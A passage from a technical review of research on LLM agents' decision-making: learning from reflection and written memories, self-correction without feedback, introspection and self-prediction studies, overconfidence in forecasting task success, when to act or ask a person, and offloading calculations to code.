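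Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Tips*, used GPT-4 in text games about cooking. In one game, the agent had to roast a purple potato but fried it on the stove. Its first tip was to use a "roast" command, which did not exist. Its second was to use the stove at a different heat, which the game did not allow. After a third failure, it wrote that it should use the oven, and this worked. The agent could tell from the game's replies that each bad tip was wrong after one attempt, whereas a lucky payout in a button game gives no sign that the lesson drawn from it is wrong.

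### Own failures, expert examples and many tasks

Lessons from an agent's own failures take little effort to collect, but they are hard to get right because the reviewer has to work out which of perhaps 30 actions caused the failure, and the record doesn't show what would have worked. In the cooking games, agents that learned this way eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time.

An expert's run shows a complete solution, so the reviewer can see where the failed attempt differed from it. With expert runs, the cooking agent stopped making errors after at most six attempts. The drawback is that this method requires an expert.

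General lessons from many tasks can help an agent with tasks it has never seen. For example, "use the oven for roasting" still applies when the next recipe needs a roasted apple instead of a potato. Chen and colleagues had a model write general tips from 48 attempts at 10 of the hardest cooking games. With these tips, GPT-4 beat conventional game-playing networks on new games at the hardest level, although the networks had trained for 100,000 games. GPT-4 also had a lot of prior knowledge about cooking, so the tips don't account for all of its advantage. The same tips worked less well in some easier games, where an ingredient might already be roasted and the agent had to leave it alone.

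Later work makes a similar distinction. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) contrasts reflections on individual runs, which it describes as fragmented and dependent on context, with experience drawn from groups of similar runs. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses scripted expert runs as memory and reports that learning from an agent's own failures did not work consistently across environments.

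### Three strategies in four games

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) compared a basic prompt with three additions. The basic prompt contained the game's manual, the history of the current episode, the present situation and the permitted actions.

- *Reflection* reviews the episode after every action and suggests improvements. The harness deletes these reviews when the episode ends.
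- The *Oracle* carries rules from one episode to the next. After each episode it adds, removes or changes one rule, and keeps the new set only if it earns a higher reward than the old one.
- The *Planner* imagines up to three steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected reward, which the agent then takes.

The Oracle is vulnerable to luck, because one fortunate episode can give a poor set of rules a score that better rules then fail to beat.

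The researchers tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The games were a two-armed bandit, Rock Paper Scissors against an opponent that favors some moves over others, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks, and Messenger, in which the agent must collect a message and deliver it without meeting an enemy. The table gives the median score of three runs for the smallest and largest models, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Higher is better in every game.

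| Model and strategy | Bandit | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, basic | 40.4 (37.5 to 41.7) | 17.2 (16.0 to 17.9) | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3) | −0.15 (−0.45 to −0.15) |
| + Reflection | 37.4 (36.4 to 38.5) | 16.4 (15.1 to 19.8) | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.0) | 0.05 (−0.35 to 0.10) |
| + Reflection and Oracle | 37 (36 to 40) | 26 (12 to 36) | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 0) |
| + Reflection and Planner | 34 (30 to 35) | 17 (15 to 28) | 1 (0 to 2) | 0 (0 to 0) |
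| Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 41.7 (40.9 to 41.9) | 22.2 (21.6 to 25.1) | 2.0 (2.0 to 2.0) | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.10) |
| + Reflection | 41.5 (41.5 to 42.8) | 26.8 (26.0 to 27.6) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.8) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.40) |
| + Reflection and Oracle | 44 (39 to 44) | 29 (15 to 30) | 2 (2 to 2) | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| + Reflection and Planner | 40 (34 to 48) | 30 (27 to 37) | 1 (1 to 2) | −1 (−1 to 1) |

On the bandit, reflection lowered the median score of all three smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, dropped the most, from 41.0 to 34.6. The reviews repeatedly contained warnings against neglecting either machine, so the agents kept switching after one machine was clearly better. Reflection helped the 70-billion-parameter model in Rock Paper Scissors and Messenger, where every run with reflection scored higher than every run without it. In Hanoi, reflection halved the model's median score,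 and every run with it scored lower than every run without it. With only three runs per condition, a complete split in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten in each game if reflection had no effect.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the added strategies mainly help smaller models in complex games. The results for reflection alone only partly fit this conclusion, because reflection lowered the Messenger scores of both middle-sized models and raised the largest model's score.

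The paper also concludes that the strategies make results unstable, and the Oracle and Planner scores do vary widely. But those scores are all whole numbers in the table, which is unlikely if each is an average over a run's episodes, as the paper says. Mistral-Nemo-12B has a median of 1.00 in Messenger with the Planner, yet in a separate test of the same combination it delivered the message in only 7.8% of episodes. Both oddities would make sense if each score came from a single episode. A single episode's score varies about 4.5 times as much as an average over 20 independent episodes, so much of the apparent instability may come from the scoring.

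In further tests on Hanoi, which used only Mistral-Nemo, the model solved the two-disk puzzle in 2% of episodes with the basic prompt, 20% with reflection, and 42% with reflection and the Oracle. Random moves solved it in 32%. Listing the legal moves in the basic prompt raised success from 2% to 44%, a bigger gain than either strategy gave. With three disks, about three-quarters of the model's moves were illegal with or without reflection. In its review, one agent correctly described the mistake of placing a bigger disk on a smaller one, but the agents kept making it.

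Newer models benefit more consistently from reflection. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran Reflexion on Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B in household, shopping and science tasks. The agents learned on one set of tasks and then attempted new ones. Reflexion had a higher average than an ordinary agent in all nine combinations of model and task type, and overall success rose from 40.6% to 52.9%, but the gain for Gemma 4 on the science tasks was only 0.3 points.

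### Review without outside feedback

When nothing outside the model indicates whether an answer is right, the reviewer is usually the same model that produced the answer, with the same blind spots. If it believes that stoves roast potatoes, it will use the stove, and that step will still look correct on review. The cooking agent discovered its mistake only because the game reported that the potato was fried.

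Even without feedback, a model can catch slips in execution by reviewing its answer, as long as it redoes the work. A model that can add a column of numbers may still drop a digit. If it does this 10% of the time, a fresh, independent check would be right 90% of the time. If the error instead comes from a false belief that makes the model wrong 95% of the time, a second attempt will usually repeat it.

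A model that reviews its answers can also change correct ones. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write several answers to a question, criticise each one and then write a final answer. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2% on questions that require combining several facts, but rose on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In a follow-up that included some deliberately wrong candidate answers, review stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were correct on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

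Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 newer open-weight models and gives a formula that explains the pattern. Let $A$ be the accuracy before review, $R$ the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and $H$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH,$$

so review helps only when $A < R/(R+H)$. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% on school mathematics problems. Review corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its correct ones, and accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on yes-or-no reading questions and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones. But it started at 89.3%, above its break-even point of about 87%, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Across the models, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on the mathematics.

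Review works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. Without any outside feedback, review raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. For every model, it turned a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.3% of questions on the other question-answering tests. But in a word game with no simple check, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell.

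Stronger models may gain less from reflection, partly because they have fewer errors to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors, apparently because stronger models' errors are harder to fix. When no feedback is available, Li and colleagues suggest generating several answers and reviewing them only if they disagree. This keeps the model from changing reliable answers, but it misses errors that the model makes every time. A failed test or an error message is a better reason to start a review.

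### Written memories over long tasks

An agent that works for weeks can collect more reviews than a prompt can hold, so builders often have a model merge and rewrite them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeated rewriting can ruin good lessons. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding a rule that transforms coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it saw all the solutions together at each update, it still solved all 19 puzzles.

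Since the 19 puzzles started from a perfect score, accuracy could only stay level or fall. In a fairer test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5%. The researchers also let newer models manage their own memories freely over 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
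| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best of many scores is expected by chance, but that is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which both ended 10 points below where they started. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its starting score. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could only add or delete them, and 76.6% when the harness kept the raw records instead.

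Written lessons can still help if the agent doesn't keep rewriting them. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had models write one to three lessons after each training task, labelled by whether the task had actually succeeded, and then merged only lessons that meant the same thing. On 168 new tasks involving simulated apps such as email and shopping, giving DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 resulting guidelines raised its success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%. An earlier version that compressed the lessons into 12 rules reached only 82.7%, so lessons that had come up just once provided much of the benefit.

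The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with fewer guidelines. Its success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 guidelines and to 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. GLM-5 gained nothing from its memory. Small differences mean little here, because about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between runs of DeepSeek with the same setup.

A lesson that many runs support can still be wrong. One common guideline told the agent to keep requesting pages of a list until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook a full first page of 5 items for the last page and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the guideline by hand because their system counted how often a lesson occurred but didn't check whether it was true.

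Deleting a false rule from an agent's memory may not remove its influence, because the agent's records still contain the actions it took under that rule, and a later review of them can produce the rule again. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the records but had the agent write fresh advice for each task and discard it afterwards. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks this way, compared with 26.7% when it stored the advice for reuse. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3.3 points. Temporary advice worked better for both models, but the results don't prove that recurring errors caused the difference.

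*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) keeps the lessons but links each one to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check whether the lesson applies to the current task. For the faulty guideline about pages, the agent could look up the page limit in the original runs.

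## Can a model predict its own choices and its own success?

An agent can review past attempts from a written record, but it has to forecast its next choice, or its chance of completing a task, before any record of the event exists. With reliable forecasts, a user could ask an agent what it would do before letting it act, and a harness could send a task to a person when the agent is likely to fail. Current models make both forecasts somewhat better than chance, but they usually expect to succeed far more often than they do.

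### Privileged access

You know directly whether you are hungry, while other people have to judge from your face or what you say. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain what introspection would mean for a language model. In the strict sense, a model introspects only if its report depends on internal states that an outside observer cannot see. A correct report is not enough to show introspection, because an outside observer might have made the same one.

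In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. When the temperature was low, Gemini correctly answered "low", noting that its recent replies had been consistent and focused. But anyone who read those replies could have drawn the same conclusion. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compares a model's guesses about its own temperature with its guesses about other models' temperatures. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models guess their own temperature no more accurately than they guess other models'.

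A stricter test gives an outside predictor the same evidence:

1. Record how model A behaves in many situations.
2. Train A on these records to predict its own behaviour.
3. Train model B on the same records to predict A's behaviour.
4. Compare their predictions in new situations.

If A wins, it probably has information about itself that the records lack. Van Duijn and colleagues report that A won when Binder and colleagues ran this test, but also describe a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the training test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage for self-prediction.

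*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method, replacing a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its later behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Models may therefore have privileged access to some kinds of their own behaviour but not others.

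### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests self-prediction in models without special training. In the four tasks of its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, the model must predict a particular word of its coming answer, predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will take after reasoning, identify which version of a question led to an answer it gave, or write clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word. The model is not allowed to reason in writing before it predicts, because it could then produce the answer and copy it.

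The dilemma task is the closest to decision-making. It collects three probabilities for options A and B:

- $p$, the average of ten answers that the model gives after step-by-step reasoning;
- $p'$, its prediction, without reasoning, of what it would conclude after reasoning;
- $p^*$, its immediate answer to the dilemma.

The distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

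$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p_A \ln\frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p_B}{q_B},$$

which is zero when they agree. If the model can foresee the effect of its reasoning, $D(p\,\|\,p')$ should be smaller than $D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. For GPT-5.2 it was much smaller on average, and Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decision without working through it.

The same result could occur if telling the model to imagine a future self that has reasoned carefully just makes its answers less extreme. Suppose the model gives option A 60% after reasoning and 95% when it answers immediately. The divergence is 0.56, but a prediction of 50%, which requires no self-knowledge, would lower it to 0.02. In Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt spread the model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which would also be consistent with the model just considering the dilemma more broadly.

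Comparing models is a better control. Across the four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 was not in this comparison, and the advantage looks small. The results table does not define its rows, but one appears to give the average self-prediction score and the others each model's average score as a predictor. If so, self-prediction scored 68.7% on the dilemmas, above the ten listed models' average of 62.5% but below Llama 3.3 70B's 70.3%. On identifying the question, self-prediction scored 39.1%, below the models' average of 43.4%.

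The outside predictors also had two disadvantages. Unlike the predictors in Binder's test, they had not been trained on the target's behaviour. The researchers also kept only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which three judge models strongly disagreed. On such dilemmas, a model that bases its predictions on its own views will do badly at predicting other models but will often be right about itself.

### Injected concepts, and what counts as introspection

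Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection by directly changing a model's internal state. He recorded the model's activity on a text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text to get a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

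The detection rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect the injection itself or only an unusual internal state. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the internal state unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even though the instructions explained the difference between injection and prompting, so their reports may mean only that they detected something unusual.

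Part of the disagreement is about the definition. Comșa and Shanahan require an accurate report and a causal link from the internal state to the report. They allow that link to run through the model's own text, so the temperature guess qualifies. Lindsey excludes it because he requires the link to be internal. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, although he says his experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation. Singh and colleagues have a similar requirement. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The rule would be accurate and have privileged access, yet few people would call it introspection. On a rival philosophical view, people know their own minds largely by inference, as they know other people's. By that standard, inferring its temperature from its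 text is not an inferior way for a model to know itself.

For someone who deploys an agent, the accuracy of a forecast matters more than its source. If another model predicts the agent as well as the agent predicts itself, they can use that model instead.

### Nine contracts

An agent's most useful forecast is whether it will succeed. In three experiments, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for this forecast.

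The first used 1,140 short Python problems. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem and attempted it in a separate conversation. All the models were overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the other families. Most models could still tell easier problems from harder ones to some extent. The researchers measured this *discrimination* as the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is the agreement between estimated probabilities and actual success rates. A model that estimates 90% for every problem it solves and 80% for every problem it fails discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

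In the second experiment, the model played a contractor. Each contract offered a programming problem that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and, if it accepted, wrote the code and learned the result. It received nine contracts in a row, and the earlier ones stayed in its prompt.

To fix the true odds, Barkan and colleagues used 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built one sequence for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, which gives $2^9 = 512$ sequences, so half of all contracts were solvable. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the problems that didn't fit.) With a success probability of $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

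$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 1 = 2p - 1.$$

A model that estimates its chance of success $p$ at 0.8 would predict earnings of 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 from all nine. The true average is $p = 0.5$, so accepting them all earns nothing on average. A model that could predict perfectly which contracts it can solve would accept only that half and earn $4.50 on average.

Declining more contracts does not help unless the model declines the right ones. If it accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and $a_F$ of the unsolvable ones, it earns on average

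$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_S - a_F)$$

dollars per contract. Accepting half of each kind at random earns nothing, just like accepting everything. Accepting 65% of the solvable ones and 35% of the others earns 15 cents.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure and greatly increased their profits. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered. It had not become better at telling which contracts it would succeed on, but being more selective let it use the ability it already had. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made roughly zero profit. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

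The prompt gave the models a good deal of help by including a reminder that some contracts were very hard and that accepting one and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. An agent without such a reminder may learn less from its failures.

### How rational were the decisions?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose almost rationally given their own estimates, and that bad estimates caused most of the models' losses. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all decisions.

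They also worked out how much value each model seemed to place on money. At the threshold $p_T$, a model with profit $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

If a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 0.7, a lost dollar counts about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as a gained one. The resulting curves all rose with profit, which the researchers count as further evidence of rationality. But the equation produces a rising curve for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, so the models could not have failed this part of the test.

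The thresholds are evidence, with two reservations. A model that accepts 95% of contracts will match a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever it bases its decisions on. The models also wrote their estimate immediately before their decision in the same answer, which makes consistency easier. The researchers infer that the models were averse to risk, but the same thresholds would appear if a model had learned to discount its own inflated estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done this when its acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence.

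A bigger gap in the evidence is that the stakes never changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied them. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored 0. Answering pays only if confidence is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, as in the contracts, and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence. An agent can thus follow a consistent threshold in one setting and fail to move it when mistakes become more expensive.

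Applying the formula to the models' stated confidence produced better scores than the models' own choices did. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because they were too overconfident.

To measure bad beliefs and bad choices separately, an experimenter needs to know the payoffs and the true probabilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design. The loss from bad beliefs is the difference in average payoff between the best action and the action that would be best if the agent's beliefs were true. The loss from bad choices is the difference in average payoff between that second action and what the agent actually does. Suppose a contract has a 30% chance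 of success and the agent believes the chance is 80%. Given that belief, the agent should accept, but accepting loses 40 cents on average. If the agent declines anyway, it avoids this loss by acting against its belief, so a good result can hide two errors that cancel out.

Newer models seem better at turning beliefs into choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, a game with hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision under stated costs, odds or thresholds. Each question was a separate prompt, so the models could not copy a number from an earlier answer. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions stayed close to the thresholds it was given, however the prompt expressed them. Weaker models often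 required more certainty when the same decision was presented as a bet. But these beliefs were about patients, players and experiments, and a model that acts sensibly on them may still overestimate itself.

### Confidence during long coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in the first two experiments because a model that reasons could solve a short problem before stating its confidence. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a reasoning model chooses contracts. The third experiment used 499 software repairs that were too long to solve before stating confidence. Ten models and settings, four of them with reasoning, gave a new confidence estimate after each of up to 70 tool calls.

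More experience with a task did not generally help the models predict their success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail too, and discrimination fell below its starting level. The reasoning models were no better than the others at calibration or discrimination.

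*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success from the task alone, from a partial attempt, or from the finished code. In one version, the copy was instructed to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate from finished code | Discrimination: task only | Finished code | Finished code, after looking for bugs |
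|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code did not help any of the three models distinguish successes from failures, although none of the differences is statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code raises a reviewing model's confidence. In one case, a copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another copy estimated 82% after reading the patch, which failed.

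Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad patches, so it added no information about which ones worked. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, though this too could be chance.

Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters. It moved in the opposite direction from the Sonnet models' estimates, perhaps because a separate copy was judging the work. The drop did not help predict which runs would fail, since Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed.

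### When to act, stop or ask

Suppose asking a person costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should ask when its true chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, an agent should act without asking only when its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that overestimates its chance by 15 points will also act when its true chance is 60%, where acting is on average 1.6 times as bad as asking.

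Without instructions about costs, models apply very different thresholds for acting rather than asking. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini began acting more often than asking at about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano only at 91%. Stating that mistakes cost four times as much and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. After training, Qwen3.5-9B decided correctly 100% of the time when the prompt supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate the accuracy itself, which the training had not taught it to do.

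Doubt expressed in an agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for a tested estimate of whether it will succeed. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or its opposite into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. Inserting doubt raised the rate at which they called a tool for help by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, about 2 points more than if the changes had been random. Designers also need to test the agent while it is working, because every model in *DelegationBench* (2026) stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

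A harness can correct inflated estimates by using records of past tasks. If an agent succeeded on 50 of the 100 tasks for which it estimated an 80% chance of success, the harness should treat its next estimate of 80% as 50%. This fixes calibration but doesn't improve discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate tasks the agent will complete from tasks it will fail. Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction made GPT's estimates almost perfectly calibrated. Discrimination was only 0.58, however, so most of the corrected estimates must lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. A company could use these estimates to decide not to let the agent merge code unchecked, but they would be little help in choosing which patches to check first.

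When confidence estimates separate successes from failures well, discarding even a small share of attempts improves accuracy. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes confidence estimates that draw on an agent's experience. Discarding the least confident tenth of attempts raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy on app-based tasks from 80.5% to 89.2%, so nearly all the discarded attempts were failures.

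An agent's confidence is currently more useful for choosing tasks than for deciding when to stop an attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 agent to match its stated confidence to the final outcome. In household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A harness could use this confidence to decide at the start which tasks to hand to a person, but it would do better to rely on outside evidence, such as a failed test, when deciding whether to stop an attempt.

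## Which parts of a decision should be left to an algorithm or a tool?

A harness that corrects an agent's stated confidence from past records already takes one part of the decision away from the model. Designers can go much further. Someone or something has to list the options, predict what each will bring, decide when to explore and do the arithmetic, but a language model need not do all of it. These are the main ways to divide the work when there are $K$ options:

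| Division | What the model does | What ordinary code does | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | picks the action | keeps the history, carries out the action | 1 per round |
| Reward prediction | estimates what each option will pay | picks an option using the estimates | often $K$ or more per round |
| Candidate proposal | names a few promising options | runs a bandit algorithm on them | as few as 1, at the start |
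| Taking turns | picks the action in some rounds | picks it in the others | a small share of rounds |
| Algorithm in words | carries out each step of a known algorithm | calls the steps in order | 3 per round on a bandit task |
| Code tool | writes a program and reads its output | runs the program | usually several per round |
| Expected utility | lists scenarios, judges and compares them | calculates averages | many for one decision |

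### Exploitation on its own

Most experiments with buttons test exploration and exploitation together, so a bad result could come from either. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested them separately. In their simplest exploitation test, the prompt listed the rewards from each of five buttons in every past round, and the model had to name the button with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often named the wrong button and tended to do worse when the history was longer or the averages were closer.

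The older models' mistakes partly explain why GPT-4 did so badly with a full list of past rounds in the 32-prompt experiment. But GPT-5-mini's perfect score doesn't show that it can explore, since always choosing the button with the highest average is a greedy strategy. A harness can do the exploring, for example by pressing a random button in 10% of rounds and letting the model choose in the rest.

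Contextual bandits were harder. A screen showed a few numbers, and each button's average reward was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Random noise was added to each reward. If blue's average is $0.8z_1 - 0.3z_2 + 0.1$ and green's is $-0.2z_1 + 0.5z_2$, then on a screen showing (0.5, −0.4), blue averages 0.62 and green −0.30. The model was given only past screens and noisy rewards, so it had to work out the weights or find another way to generalise. With two numbers and two buttons, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat linear regression, the standard method for fitting such weights. Regression had an advantage because it assumes the correct kind of formula, which was not in the prompt.

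Harris and Slivkins therefore added a test in which that assumption was wrong. The context described a room in words, and the model chose between five actions, such as eating the food or pressing the button. Pressing the button gave an average reward of 0.9 if its colour matched the time of day and there was no bear in the room, and much less otherwise. Linear regression can't represent this rule exactly and found the best action only 70% of the time, but it still clearly beat every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Describing the room in words did not help the models much, probably because they still had to learn from a long column of numerical rewards.

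### Summaries and code

A contextual history has no short exact summary, but the harness can select from it. Harris and Slivkins tried three ways of doing this. *Nearest neighbours* shows only the past rounds whose contexts were most like the present one. *Clustering* groups similar contexts and shows each group's average reward for each button. A combined version shows only the groups nearest to the present context.

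With two numbers, two buttons and 4,000 past rounds (far more than GPT-4 could read), GPT-4 chose correctly about 80 to 90% of the time with each of the three summaries. Chain of thought lowered this to between 60 and 85%. With five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o got about 50% right with nearest neighbours and 60% with the combined version, while plain clustering was little better than guessing. One likely reason is that neighbours are further away when there are more numbers to match. If past rounds are evenly spread, a box containing 10 of 4,000 covers about 5% of each number's range when there are two numbers, while a box containing 10 of 1,000 covers about 40% when there are five, so the nearest rounds may be a poor guide to the present one.

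Selecting the right data for the prompt can matter more than using a bigger model. In a film recommendation task with 20 films and rewards from 0 to 5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.46 when given the full history, and the smaller GPT-5-nano averaged 2.73. When the prompt showed only the ten most similar users, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.83 and GPT-5-nano averaged 3.86. Linear regression scored 4.06, but the researchers had generated the ratings with a simplified mathematical model that may have favored it.

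Another option is to let the model write and run Python. This greatly improved GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the small numerical task, where GPT-4 with code beat GPT-5.2 without it. But the GPT-4 experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours with the code tool, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. On the task with the room, GPT-4o with code did worst of all the set-ups. A tool helps only if the model chooses a suitable method. GPT-5 models might choose better, but the study did not test them with code. The statistical tool given to the models choosing experiments did not reliably raise their scores either.

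If every round needs the same calculation, the harness should do it. A laptop can run the regression in seconds or less, and this removes the risk that the model writes a different program each time. Giving the model a code tool makes more sense when the right calculation varies between decisions and nobody can specify it in advance.

### Proposing what to try

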